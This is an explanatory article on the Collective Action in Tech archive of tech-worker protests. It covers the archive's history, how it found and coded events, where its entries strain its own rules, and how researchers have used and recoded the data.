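# The Collective Action in Tech archive: how it defines, collects and codes protests by tech workers

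## What is the Collective Action in Tech archive, and can it still be used?

Collective Action in Tech (CAIT) is a volunteer organising and research project in the technology industry. Its archive is an open database of protests, petitions, strikes, union drives and similar acts by groups of tech workers, which CAIT defines broadly to include software engineers, warehouse staff and delivery riders. Each of the 506 entries describes one publicly reported event, the earliest from 1969 and the latest from April 2022. Anyone may still copy and analyse the data, but no newer entries have been made public, so the archive is now a historical dataset.

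### People and purpose

JS Tan and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya are the archive's named creators. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022), the idea came from Tan, a former tech worker who had helped to organise colleagues at Microsoft. Nedzhvetskaya, a sociologist of technology and labour, was then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. Others were also involved early on. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes the founders as former tech workers, union organisers and a sociologist. An older list of maintainers on CAIT's website includes Ben Tarnoff, a cofounder of *Logic Magazine*, and Clarissa Redwine, who had organised for the union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter.

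The project's code repository dates from 29 March 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In the preceding year, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, the company's work on artificial intelligence for military drones. In November 2018, Google staff around the world had also walked out after the *New York Times* revealed a $90 million exit payout to an executive accused of sexual misconduct. In a call for contributions, Collective Action in Tech (2020) reported that the number of actions in the archive had tripled each year from 2017 to 2019.

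Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) wrote in the repository's introductory file (README), *Collective Action in Tech*, that the archive was meant to provide data on organising in the industry, show the connections between separate efforts, and "build worker power in tech". Its makers have always been open about taking a side. CAIT recalled in early 2022 that they started from the idea that workers themselves, rather than journalists or managers, should say what their movement is. This fits a little awkwardly with the method, because nearly all the entries come from searches of news reports. As of 2021, members of the public had contributed only about 5 per cent of them, according to Boag and colleagues. Users should bear the compilers' partisanship in mind, but they can check the entries because the archive pairs its descriptions with links to the underlying sources.

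### What a record looks like

In the README an entry has three parts. The newest one, with its description paraphrased, runs as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 2022-04-29 |
| Description | Some 100 workers at Amazon's warehouse in Shakopee, Minnesota, walked out over low pay and the lack of time off for Eid. They wanted Amazon to restore a raise of $3 an hour and to allow unlimited voluntary time off for religious events. Members of the Awood Center, a local group for East African workers, joined them. |
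| Link | The address of a published source |

Some entries cover more than a single day or workplace. One of the oldest describes how Black employees of IBM founded the National Black Workers' Alliance of IBM in 1970. They collected internal salary figures and supported colleagues who faced retaliation, according to CAIT's review of 2020. CAIT also built a public website for browsing the archive, where each action had a numbered page. The archive also sorts actions by type of employment, which the README's table leaves out.

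### The repository and its terms

Tan and Nedzhvetskaya kept the data on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share files, and released it under the Unlicense. This places the data in the public domain, so anyone may copy, alter or sell it without permission. The linked news articles still belong to their publishers. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya ask journalists who use the data to link to the repository and academics to cite it under both their names with the year 2020, but the Unlicense doesn't legally require either. They also called the repository a "live document" and invited readers to add missing actions through an online form.

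The whole repository takes up about 33 megabytes on GitHub, and a user can download it as one compressed tar.gz file. It contains the README, a plain text file in Markdown format with the table of dates, descriptions and links. A few lines of code can turn that table into a spreadsheet. The repository also contains Jupyter notebooks, which combine program code with the tables and charts it produces. They include the notebook in which CAIT analysed the events of 2020, so readers can check how CAIT arrived at some of its published figures.

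The maintainers never issued numbered releases, and the requested citation gives the year 2020 for every version of the data. Two papers with identical citations may therefore use different sets of entries. It would help for anyone using the archive now to state the number of entries in their copy and its date.

### Where the record stops

The archive grew quickly and then stopped growing. CAIT counted 114 actions for 2019 and 119 for 2020. In early 2022 it put the total at more than 481, and the README gives 506 as of 18 March 2023. Collecting may have ended in spring 2022, however, because the newest event in the file, the Shakopee walkout, took place eleven months before the README's date. The README lists 26 events from the first four months of 2022, about as many as the whole rise from 481 to 506, and none from later. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects,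 also gives the number as 506 in its entry *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), dated 9 May 2022. That date would fit an end in spring 2022, but the Field Guide's editors last changed the entry in July 2026 and could have added the figure at any time between.

The maintainers have since added a notice at the top of the README. They describe the repository as deprecated, meaning that it remains available but people should no longer rely on it, and say the data has moved to "a different system". They refer readers to CAIT's main website for details. The notice is probably at least as old as the last change to the repository that Ecosyste.ms records, which was on 1 December 2023.

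The notice does not name the new system, but the repository includes an automated job named after Airtable, an online database service, and a software library for reading Airtable data. The volunteers most likely kept their master copy in Airtable and used the job to copy it to GitHub. If so, the "migration" would have meant little more than turning off the copying. This is a guess based on file names, and it does not show whether anyone kept adding entries.

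Public evidence suggests that the archive has no later entries. The browsing website is not the newer system in any useful sense, since CAIT was already directing readers to it at the end of 2020. *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, by Anonymous and Chau, two fellows of a 2023 professional ethics programme, cites the website's numbered pages and reports 506 actions from 1969 to 2022, the same total as the README. The Civic Tech Field Guide now labels the site "put to rest". *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) plots CAIT's data only until 2023, next to a newspaper count that runs to March 2025. As of August 2026, CAIT's description of itself mentions the archive as a source for other people's work but gives no newer total and no successor database. If a private table with later records exists, a researcher would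 have to ask CAIT for it.

CAIT's members still seem to be active, even though its database does not. The Civic Tech Field Guide's separate listing, *Collective Action in Tech*, marks the whole organisation "Inactive", with a last change in November 2025. But the page of August 2026 names seven maintainers, including Tan, and invites workers to get in touch with their stories. Nedzhvetskaya, who was on the earlier list, is gone, and Cella Sum and Michelle Bao are new, so somebody has revised the page. Tan and Redwine have also published a book, *Against Tech Oligarchy*, and the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots network of organisers, has run an excerpt. A conference for tech organisers that CAIT helped to start in 2023 continues under the name Circuit Breakers, and the Tech Workers Coalition's *CIRCUIT BREAKERS '26* (2026) announced a gathering in New York for that October. Volunteers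 from across the movement run the conference, so it is better evidence that the movement is active than that CAIT is.

### Why archiving was not enough

CAIT had begun to turn its attention to workers' own accounts long before the entries stopped. In its 2020 call for contributions, when it had logged 107 actions so far that year, it asked participants to write about what had moved them to organise, what obstacles they had met and what they had learned. It offered to interview people who preferred to talk, and it accepted anonymous contributions because workers take risks when they speak out.

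CAIT made its reasoning explicit in early 2022, writing that archiving alone could not convey "the nuance of organizing", do justice to the campaigns that workers had won, or teach others much from the ones they had lost. The Shakopee entry, for example, records how many people walked out and what they wanted, but not how they persuaded one another to do it, which is what another group of workers would most like to know.

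Changes in the movement gave CAIT another reason. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya had argued at the end of 2020 that organisers might do better to rely less on public gestures and build a base of support first, because firms were dismissing outspoken employees and the pandemic was keeping office staff at home. By their account to MIT Technology Review, roughly this happened in 2021, as the number of actions fell and workers turned from open letters, which a group can write fairly quickly, to forming unions, which takes far longer. A database of public events can record an open letter at once, but it can record a union drive only when the workers go public, perhaps after years of quiet effort. The archive's entry on Nava United, a union at a company that builds software for public services, mentions two years of organising before the announcement.

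CAIT adopted a new mission to bring veteran organisers' experience into current campaigns. Its Embedded Organizers programme would pair veterans with new union drives and pay them a small stipend, for which CAIT sought donations. CAIT also announced a Tech Union Compendium, a collection of all the American tech unions that had gone public, with a monthly series of interviews and essays by their organisers. Both plans put volunteers' time into helping workers organise, and maintaining the archive required that same time. The archive's last entry and the new mission fall within a few months of each other, though CAIT has not said that the entries end because volunteers' time was needed elsewhere.

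### Who has used the data

CAIT says the archive has been a primary source for four academic publications. It gives only where they appeared: FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing; *The Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*; CSCW, a venue for research on computing and cooperative work; and *ILR Review*, a journal of labour relations. Boag and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the FAccT paper. They classified 150 of the roughly 500 actions then in the archive and called it the most comprehensive documentation of its kind they knew of.

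Some of the other academic use comes from inside the project. MIT DUSP's *JS Tan ILR Review Article* names three authors, two of whom, Tan and Emily Mazo, are CAIT maintainers. The CSCW item is harder to identify. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) was published there, and Sum is a maintainer, but the paper draws on interviews with 44 worker-organisers and mentions CAIT as an example of a community-driven repository. The list of four is therefore fair evidence that the data is good enough to publish from, but weaker evidence that independent researchers have scrutinised it.

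Journalists have drawn on it more often. CAIT says dozens of articles have done so, in *The Guardian*, *TIME* and *WIRED* among others, and Progressive International (2021), a network of left-wing organisations that CAIT joined that year, republished its review of 2020. The figures in such pieces are worth checking before repeating. MIT Technology Review, using CAIT's analysis, reported in February 2022 that tech workers had formed twelve unions in 2021, but CAIT reported fourteen when it announced its new mission. The two may have defined "tech" or "formed" differently, but neither text explains the difference. Thomas Kochan of MIT's Sloan School of Management also cited CAIT in a 2022 review of American workers' organising efforts.

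The archive won a 2023 MIT Prize for Open Data, which the university's libraries and School of Science award to MIT-affiliated researchers who share or use open data. MIT Libraries' *2023 MIT Prize for Open Data* lists Tan, by then a graduate student in urban planning at MIT, and Nedzhvetskaya among the winners. *Rewarding excellence in open data* (Fay, 2023) reports that ten projects won from more than 80 nominees and that the award included $2,500 in cash. The ceremony took place on 24 October 2023, a year and a half after the newest event in the database.

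Researchers have kept using the archive since, with adjustments. Anonymous and Chau matched its 477 entries from 2007 onwards to discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. While doing so, they gathered more than a hundred improvements to the records, including additional news sources, and listed contributing them to CAIT as future work. The public total has not changed since. Abdalla, who studied protest at Google and Microsoft, used the archive only as a comparison and ran a new search of American newspapers. This was because of the archive's scope, not its age. Abdalla also wanted to include people who had resigned or leaked documents on their own, and CAIT's archive is for acts that workers take together.

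## Which events count, and how are they found?

The archive's rules for inclusion are in three footnotes to *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) in *The Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*. An event must be "collective", present "evidence of action" and involve "tech workers". Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define each term more precisely than everyday usage does. The README has only a short rule about which industries count, so someone submitting an event would not learn the other rules from it.

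The preprint of *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, which sets out the rules, is dated 5 August 2021. The archive already had more than 300 entries by then, and CAIT's volunteers probably chose many of them before anyone had written the rules down in this form.

### The three tests

An event is collective if it involves at least two employees who see themselves as a group with a shared cause. This is close to the sociologist Doug McAdam's definition, quoted by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, in which two or more people coordinate at least a little to change some part of social life or to resist a change. CAIT also requires that the cause matter to a "broader public", meaning people with no employment or financial tie to the company. This excludes shareholders, the company's customers and businesses with shared interests, so a campaign by employees only for a higher dividend would not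 count. A narrower grievance can qualify if the group argues that it arises from a public cause. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give the example of a firing that colleagues believe was retaliation for a recent protest.

The two-person minimum rules out some of the industry's best-known acts of dissent. Abdalla mentions two people whose acts would not qualify on their own: Jack Poulson, a scientist who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research. Anonymous leaks to the press made up 33 of the 153 actions Abdalla found at Google and Microsoft, the same number as petitions and other quiet internal protests combined. The rule might not exclude all 33 leaks, because some of the leakers may have worked together. Group resignations do count. The archive has an entry for more than 60 employees who left the cryptocurrency exchange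 Coinbase in October 2020, after its chief executive said staff should not engage in social activism at work.

The group must present evidence of action, which means trying to communicate its cause to people outside the group. The audience can be the general public or just other employees, so a petition on a company message board and a picket line both count. Lawsuits count only if a court has granted them class-action status, which lets a few claimants represent many, or if they lead to further collective action. Actions started by management do not count. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note that managers rarely act collectively because they have enough power to act alone.

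The archive counts as a tech worker anyone who works in the technology industry, or did so within the last year, whatever their job. The industry includes hardware, software, internet and social media companies as well as online retailers, so Amazon's warehouse staff count. It doesn't include neighbouring industries such as video games and digital media. Academics who study technology can also count, as can students and interns preparing to enter the industry.

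The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* can illustrate how the rules apply, although it is too recent for the README's list of entries, which ends in April 2022. In the letter, dated 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They signed a common text, which is good evidence that they saw themselves as a group. The pace of AI development also matters to people who have no stake in the companies. The group plainly took its cause outside itself by writing to a government, and the rules don't require the target to be the employer. The signatories also work in the software industry, which includes AI companies.

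Someone coding the letter for the archive would still need to find out who started it, because a letter started by a company's management would not count. Later support from executives would not disqualify it. If the letter qualified, it would probably be a single entry, however many people signed it and however many companies they worked for. The archive has a single entry for a December 2019 letter against India's new citizenship law, although the signatories worked at Google, Facebook and other companies.

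### How CAIT found events

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan gathered their data from Nexis Uni, a news database that many universities subscribe to. They limited the search to the computing and information technology industry and looked for articles in which a term for collective action appeared within 25 words of a term for employment.

| Type of term | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Collective action | boycott, discuss, lawsuit, letter, negotiat, open letter, petition, protest, strike, union, walk out |
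| Employment | contract, employee, labor, worker |

Each term ends in a wildcard, so "negotiat" finds "negotiate", "negotiating" and "negotiations". The 25-word limit favours articles about workers taking action over articles that mention a strike at the top and employees at the bottom. But "discuss" and "contract" together would still catch a report of two firms discussing a supply contract, so someone has to read the results and discard the irrelevant ones. The lists don't include "driver", "courier" or "staff", so a story about striking delivery riders would match only if the reporter also used a word such as "workers" nearby, as most reporters probably would.

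Nedzhvetskaya and Tan don't report how many articles their search returned or how many they read. Abdalla's newspaper search gives some idea of the work involved. It returned 11,859 articles about Google and Microsoft alone. Two people sifted them and settled disagreements by discussion. From their titles, 1,201 articles looked relevant, and 154 of those, about 1.3 per cent of all the articles returned, proved relevant when read in full. Abdalla's query didn't limit the distance between search terms, so CAIT's search probably returned a smaller share of irrelevant articles, but it covered a whole industry.

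To keep the archive up to date, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also used Google Alerts and drew on a network of industry organisers and reporters who cover tech labour. They opened the archive to public submissions, hoping to hear about events outside the United States and at smaller companies. About 5 per cent of entries came from the public, which is roughly 15 to 24 entries, since the archive had between 300 and 481 in 2021.

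A tip from an organiser could tell CAIT where to look, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that the archive contains only actions that a news publication has reported. Collective Action in Tech described its original goal as archiving all "publicly reported" protests. In practice, the volunteers may have been a little more flexible about what counted as a news publication. The entry on the first collective agreement at Bosch.IO, a subsidiary of the German engineering company Bosch, refers to an interview in German with members of the works council, which represents employees there. Either a news publication or a union could have published that interview.

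The need for a published report also limits which internal actions CAIT can record. A petition that only colleagues can see passes the test for evidence of action, but CAIT could record it only once it became public. In September 2019, for example, Google employees compiled an internal document with 45 reported cases of discrimination and retaliation. The archive has an entry for it, presumably because somebody told a journalist. CAIT would miss a similar document at a company where nobody talked to the press, even though the document would meet every test.

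Tan and Nedzhvetskaya do not explain in the README or the chapter who reviewed the forms submitted online or what a reviewer had to confirm. Collective Action in Tech promised "extensive steps to validate our sources" in its 2020 call for contributions, but that promise concerned stories and interviews for its website and may not have applied to the archive. Anyone who needs to rely on a particular entry can check it against the linked source.

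### Entries that strain the rules

Tan and Nedzhvetskaya exclude gaming and digital media in the README, yet the same file lists an April 2022 walkout at Activision Blizzard, a video game company. Employees there objected to the end of a vaccine requirement and wanted to choose whether to work remotely. The archive also includes the October 2021 walkout at Netflix over a Dave Chappelle comedy special that many employees considered transphobic. That entry less clearly breaks the rule, because Netflix could be classed as an internet company rather than a media company.

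These were not oversights by a single volunteer, because Collective Action in Tech discussed the Netflix walkout at some length in its review of 2021 and counted new unions at the *New York Times* and the broadcaster NPR among the year's twelve new American tech unions. It also described union contracts at two Spotify-owned podcast companies as among the first for office workers in the tech industry in recent years.

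There is a reasonable case for including most of these. The union at the *New York Times* represents software engineers, designers and data analysts, who do the same work as those at Google, and a tech firm owns the podcast companies. But the README's rule is about a company's core business, so the *Times* and NPR don't qualify. Without those two, CAIT would have counted ten new unions in 2021. Researchers who want a strict definition of the industry will have to remove such entries themselves, after deciding whether the job, the employer or the owner matters.

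The word "employee" is harder to apply. In March 2022 thousands of sellers on the online marketplace Etsy planned a week-long strike over a rise in its fee on each sale from 5 to 6.5 per cent. Etsy doesn't employ these sellers. They run their own small businesses and pay Etsy for a service, so they look more like customers. The archive also includes a strike by Black creators on TikTok and a protest by GitHub users who changed their profile pictures to demand that the company drop its contracts with US immigration authorities. Uber and Lyft drivers fit better, even though the companies call them independent contractors, because the companies set their pay and can dismiss them. CAIT's definition of a tech worker clearly covers gig workers. If it also covers anyone who earns money through a platform, it is hard to say why it should exclude ordinary users.

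The archive's entry on Ukraine fits several of its rules poorly. In February 2022 thousands of volunteer hackers knocked Russian government websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Many of the volunteers worked in Ukraine's tech industry, and the war was a matter of public concern. But others came from abroad, and Tan and Nedzhvetskaya don't say in the entry whether they worked in tech. Ukraine's minister for digital transformation also announced a volunteer "IT Army", so part of the effort came from a government. The rules exclude actions started by company management but don't cover actions started by a state. It is also doubtful whether knocking a website offline is an attempt to present a cause to anyone. The entry is easier to defend as a record of what tech workers did in the war than as a collective action under the written rules.

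Some entries record no action by workers. One is Amazon's December 2021 settlement with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees union elections and hears complaints about employers. Amazon agreed to let its workers organise more freely and to email them about their rights. The settlement matters to anyone following the movement, and workers' earlier complaints presumably led to it, but it is an outcome rather than an action by workers. A count that includes both the complaints and the settlement counts the same dispute more than once.

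The rule against actions by management is hard to apply in some cases. In January 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and the Internet Archive took their websites offline to protest against anti-piracy bills in the US Congress. The archive includes these blackouts, although employees can't normally shut down a large website without the consent of the people who run it. More than 2,900 people in the Belarusian tech sector, including senior managers and investors, signed a letter against the country's disputed election in August 2020. That entry is easier to accept because the rule allows managers to join an action that they didn't start.

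Some entries, at the other extreme, are about individuals. In January 2022 a former Amazon engineer started an online petition for a bill in Washington State that would give workers access to their personnel files. Other tech workers planned to testify for the bill, which may be why the petition was included. Another entry covers Jana Jumpp, an Amazon employee in Indiana who collected reports of coronavirus infections at the company's warehouses early in the pandemic, and Katie Doan, who did the same at Amazon's grocery chain, Whole Foods. By April 2020 Jumpp had logged at least 500 cases. According to the entry, the two women had never spoken, so it is hard to argue that they saw themselves as a group. But both depended on many colleagues for information, and a generous reader could treat those networks as the group.

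For lawsuits, the rule requires class-action status or further collective action. The archive includes a sex discrimination suit that four former Google engineers filed against the company in August 2020, but records only that they hoped to bring a class action. The entry doesn't explain why the suit was included. The volunteers may have expected the court to allow a class action, or they may have counted the suit as part of the wider protests at Google.

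The rule about the broader public is the hardest to reconcile with the archive. In August 2019 Amazon workers in Eagan, Minnesota, protested because their warehouse had too few parking spaces and they risked fines and towing charges of hundreds of dollars. It is difficult to see how this mattered to people with no tie to Amazon. The archive also includes many strikes over pay, such as one in 2011 by LG workers in Nanjing who earned less than their Korean colleagues at the same plant.

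The archive's entries fit a generous reading of the test much better than a strict one, which would exclude a large number of ordinary pay disputes. On the generous reading, low pay and poor conditions at large companies always concern the public, because they affect local wages and what other employers can get away with. That view is reasonable, and CAIT's members probably share it, but it means the test excludes few workplace disputes. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every event in the archive is about ethics or the effects of technology on society.

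### One event or two?

The archive has two entries dated 3 February 2022 for the same announcement, the formation of Nava United, a union at the public-services software company Nava. One records that workers formed the union with a supermajority of their colleagues, and the other that they did so after two years of organising and want the company to recognise it. A third entry, dated 25 March, records that Nava recognised the union. This entry is legitimate because the archive records the separate steps of a campaign, although recognition is strictly speaking the company's act.

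Tan and Nedzhvetskaya's file has other pairs like this. Two entries for 23 December 2019 describe a walkout at an Amazon warehouse in Sacramento, and in both, 36 of about 100 workers on the shift left early after reading out their demands for paid time off. Two entries for 19 July 2019 use almost the same words to describe Uber and Lyft drivers delivering a letter to Uber's headquarters in San Francisco. This probably happened because volunteers worked from different news articles and nobody compared the results. Sorting the entries by date and company would expose most such pairs, but would miss duplicates with different dates.

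Other entries combine events that could be listed separately. A single entry covers walkouts on three days in 2012 at a Foxconn factory in Zhengzhou, and another covers strikes by Deliveroo riders in 16 British cities in September 2019. But the archive has separate entries for Amazon, Google and Microsoft employees' plans to join the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. A coder could defend either approach, but because the archive uses both, entries vary in how much they cover.

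When Boag and colleagues classified the archive's entries on ethical issues, they split any entry that described more than one action, such as a letter and a strike. This turned 139 entries into 150 actions, an increase of about 8 per cent. Removing duplicates would lower the count, but the two corrections might not cancel out, especially for a single company or year. Anyone who counts events in the archive should therefore first choose a unit, such as a letter, a day of striking or a whole dispute, and then recode the entries to match.

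## What is recorded about each action?

The README lists a date, description and link for each action. CAIT must have recorded more than that, because its reports also sort actions by company, country, tactic, issue and kind of worker. The README doesn't explain these other fields, so a reader has to infer their names and contents from the work of people who have used them.

### The fields

| Field | Content | Basis |
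|---|---|---|
| Date | A single day, under the heading "YYYYMMDD" | README |
| Description | Free text, from one sentence to a long paragraph | README |
| Link | The address of a source; a record may have several | README; Anonymous and Chau |
| Company | A label, probably with room for several names | Inferred from CAIT's counts by company |
| Location | Apparently city, region and country, or "online" | Inferred |
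| Type of action | Labels such as open letter, strike and protest, probably more than one if needed | Inferred from CAIT's reports |
| Issue | Tags such as "ethics", probably more than one if needed | Inferred from CAIT's reports |
| Kind of worker | Tags from a list of eleven, with several allowed | Anonymous and Chau |
| Participants | A number, often missing | Inferred from Nedzhvetskaya and Tan |

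Some dates in Tan and Nedzhvetskaya's file are almost certainly placeholders for an unknown day. The entry for the Knights League, an informal union of Chinese delivery workers, has the date 31 December, but its text gives only 2018 as the start. The founding of IBM's National Black Workers' Alliance has the date 1 January 1970. A chart of actions by month would therefore show too many around New Year.

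Volunteers seem to have taken some descriptions straight from news articles. One entry on Facebook moderators begins "But for the past seven months", which only makes sense in the middle of an article. The descriptions also seem to be the only place where the archive records what happened after an action. The entry for a union drive by Foodora couriers in Canada in May 2019 adds that the company announced in April 2020 that it was leaving the country. CAIT's reports mention no field for outcomes or for linking actions in the same campaign, so anyone studying which protests succeed would have to code outcomes themselves.

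In the README, the description of a December 2021 protest by Foxconn's temporary workers ends with the stray words "chennai-tamil nadu-india", which someone probably pasted from a separate location field.

Choosing which company to record is harder when a contractor employs the workers. Accenture employed many of the moderators who reviewed posts for Facebook, and BDS Connected Solutions employed staff who worked for Google Fiber. A coder could name the contractor, the client or both. In their chapter, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list a 2019 protest by contract moderators under Facebook, where most readers would look for it.

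CAIT uses the word "struggles" for the issues behind actions. In an analysis of protests during the pandemic, it named four: working conditions, pay and benefits, unfair labour practices, and ethics. There may be others, since CAIT also counted anti-racist actions in 2020, which do not clearly fit any of the four. At the time of the analysis, 43 of the 107 actions recorded in 2020 had a further tag, "coronavirus". The archive also distinguished online from in-person actions. More than 80 per cent of the coronavirus-related actions took place in person, compared with about half of the others.

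The type of worker is the only field with a published list of values. According to Anonymous and Chau, the tags cover white-collar, blue-collar, knowledge, retail, gig, contract and in-house workers, as well as interns, content creators, the open source community and "other". Some tags describe a job and others the terms of employment, so many workers need two. For example, a warehouse worker employed directly by Amazon is both blue-collar and in-house. The counts for all eleven tags would therefore add up to more than the number of actions.

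### Coding the letter against Project Maven

The Google employees' letter of 2018 is among the best-documented actions in the archive, yet a coder has to make a judgement about most of the fields. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt*, the letter asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. A full record might look like this:

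| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2018-05-30 | README |
| Description | Employees campaigned for Google to end its Maven contract. Nearly 5,000 signed an internal petition and dozens resigned. | README, paraphrased |
| Link | The address of a news article | README |
| Company | Google | Chapter by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan |
| Location | United States, or online | Inferred |
| Type of action | Open letter | Chapter |
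| Issue | Ethics | Inferred |
| Kind of worker | White-collar, in-house | Inferred |
| Participants | 5,000 | Chapter |

The archive's date for the letter is at least eight weeks late, since Common Dreams (2018) reported on the letter on 4 April. The coder may have used the date of a news report, because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite a *New York Times* article about the dispute that was published on 30 May. The same thing seems to have happened with the "Group of Nine", Google engineers who refused to build a security feature that the company needed for military contracts. Their entry is dated 21 June 2018, although according to its description they refused "earlier this year". Google had announced in early June that it would not renew the Maven contract. Sorting the entries by date would therefore place the engineers' refusal after that decision, whereas Boag and colleagues describe the refusal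 as part of the pressure that came before it.

The number of participants depends on when someone counted. Common Dreams reported more than 3,000 signatures, Boag and colleagues give 4,000, and the README lists nearly 5,000. All three could be right, because employees kept signing. Employers and unions can also disagree, as when Amazon counted 340 strikers in Leipzig in March 2014 and the union counted nearly 500. For petitions, coders may have to decide whose signatures to count. A 2018 petition against Microsoft's work for US immigration authorities had more than 300,000 signatures, but only 500 were from employees. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan recorded 500 rather than the total, which suits an archive of workers' actions.

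The type of action is also debatable. The README and Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, call the document an internal petition, while Common Dreams calls it a letter circulating inside the company. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan label it an "Open Letter", which fits the publicity it received better than how employees first shared it. Their table also leaves out the resignations, which a coder could record as a second type of action or in a separate entry.

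The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the Tech Workers Coalition followed the letter with a petition asking Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay out of defence contracts. The README doesn't list the petition separately in 2018, though it had a different organiser from the letter and three more targets. Counting the petition as a separate action, with its own entry, would be more consistent with how CAIT recorded the Group of Nine.

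### "Precarious" workers and "office" workers

CAIT's annual reviews combine the worker tags into two broad groups, which changed from year to year. In its review of 2020, CAIT contrasted white-collar workers with precarious ones. It counted an action as precarious if it involved gig, contract or blue-collar workers. Anonymous and Chau later took this rule from CAIT's published notebook.

The rule is broad enough to count Amazon's permanent warehouse staff as precarious because they are blue-collar, however secure their contracts. It also covers actions by mixed groups. In 2019 more than 900 Google workers signed a letter about the company's treatment of temporary staff, which organisers described as a "historical coalition" of full-time employees and contractors (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2019). The contractors' involvement is enough to make the action precarious, even if most signatories had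 permanent white-collar jobs. Some actions could therefore be both precarious and white-collar.

For 2021, Collective Action in Tech divided workers into "office" and "non-office" instead. It didn't formally define these terms, but it listed the new unions at Alphabet and Change.org under office workers and those at the food delivery companies Imperfect Foods and HelloFresh under non-office workers. It also described Facebook's content moderators as non-office workers, although they review posts on a screen and some of them protested in 2020 because they had to return to the office. CAIT may have based this label more on their status as contractors than on where they worked.

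Applying both schemes to the same workers shows how they differ:

| Workers | 2020 scheme | 2021 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouse staff | Precarious | Non-office |
| Facebook's contract moderators | Precarious | Non-office |
| Contract software testers in Microsoft's offices | Precarious | Probably office |
| Apple shop staff with only the "retail worker" tag | Not precarious | Probably non-office |

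The two reviews also differ in coverage, with worldwide figures for 2020 but only United States figures for 2021. A reader who compared precarious workers' actions in 2020 with non-office workers' actions in 2021 could mistake the change in definition and coverage for a fall in protest. Applying one rule to the original tags for every year is safer.

### How researchers have recoded the entries

Researchers with more specific questions have added their own categories. Boag and colleagues wanted to know which tactics tech workers use and which they have yet to try. They took the 150 actions they had obtained by splitting up the archive's "ethics" entries to the end of 2021, and applied the list of 198 methods in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), by the American political scientist Gene Sharp. The methods range from letters and mock funerals to strikes and sit-ins.

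At least one of the four researchers coded each action. When they were unsure or disagreed, they discussed the case and looked for more information. One person may therefore have coded many of the clear cases alone, but Boag and colleagues published the full table with their codes, so other researchers can check the coding.

Letters and group petitions accounted for 73 of the 150 actions. Boag and colleagues call this a majority, though it is slightly under half. They also found 13 assemblies of protest or support, 11 protest strikes and 9 "alternative social institutions", such as unions. The other 44 actions used a wide range of methods or didn't fit Sharp's list. The sample covers actions about ethics and leaves out most disputes over pay, so these counts are not evidence that tech workers rarely strike or form unions.

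Lawsuits didn't fit Sharp's list because he was mainly interested in the power people have when they withhold their labour or cooperation, and a lawsuit relies on the power of the courts. The list also had no exact place for social media campaigns, pressure through shareholders or virtual walkouts in which employees close their laptops. Some of the matches Boag and colleagues made are loose. They classified Amazon employees' support for a shareholder resolution on climate change as "delivering symbolic objects", although the employees were trying to win a vote. Other actions fitted several methods. The Never Again pledge of 2016, in which tech workers refused to help build a register of Muslims, was a letter and a petition, and its name also worked as a slogan.

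In their chapter, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan were more interested in why workers thought they should have a say. From more than 300 entries, they chose 25, dated from 2013 to 2020, that directly mentioned or involved AI. For each, they recorded the kind of AI worker and the claim the workers made. "Designers" build or apply AI systems. "Trainers" supply data, do work that an AI system can't do alone, or have their work controlled by one. The table also has a label for AI ethicists, who study the harm that AI systems may cause.

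An action could involve more than one claim. Counting the rows of their table gives the following totals:

| Claim | Meaning | Actions (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of one's labour | Workers object to how others use what they have made | 15 |
| Subjection | The AI system harms the workers themselves | 11 |
| Proximate knowledge | Workers understand the system's effects because they work closely with it | 8 |

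All ten actions that involved trainers included a claim of subjection. Only one action by designers without trainers did, a June 2020 letter asking Microsoft to end its contract with the Seattle police. Its signers said they had witnessed or suffered police violence at protests. In the same month, Google employees asked their company to stop selling technology to police forces, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan coded their letter as a claim about the product of one's labour. The demands were similar, so the coding must have depended on how the workers argued for them. A coder would need to read the letters to tell the two apart, because a short description in the archive might not include the argument.

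The definition of a trainer also affects which events count as AI protests. The 25 rows include a petition for hazard pay for Facebook moderators returning to the office during the pandemic. AI was not the main issue, but moderators do work that automated systems can't. A researcher who wanted only protests about AI itself would probably leave the petition out. Another row covers more than 45 strikes by Chinese food delivery workers during 2019, and it is one of four rows that don't give a number of participants.

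Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, distinguished social activism from labour activism to test whether social activism at a company made later labour activism more likely. Labour activism concerns "bread-and-butter" issues, which would normally include pay and job security. Social activism comes from professionals' interest in doing work that benefits society, so the Maven letter would be a clear example. The paper's definition of a tech worker is much narrower than CAIT's and covers only professionals, such as software engineers, product managers and user interface designers. Tan, Luka and Mazo describe their data set as original, but Collective Action in Tech lists their journal, *ILR Review*, among the archive's academic users, so they may have adapted CAIT's entries or combined them with new material.

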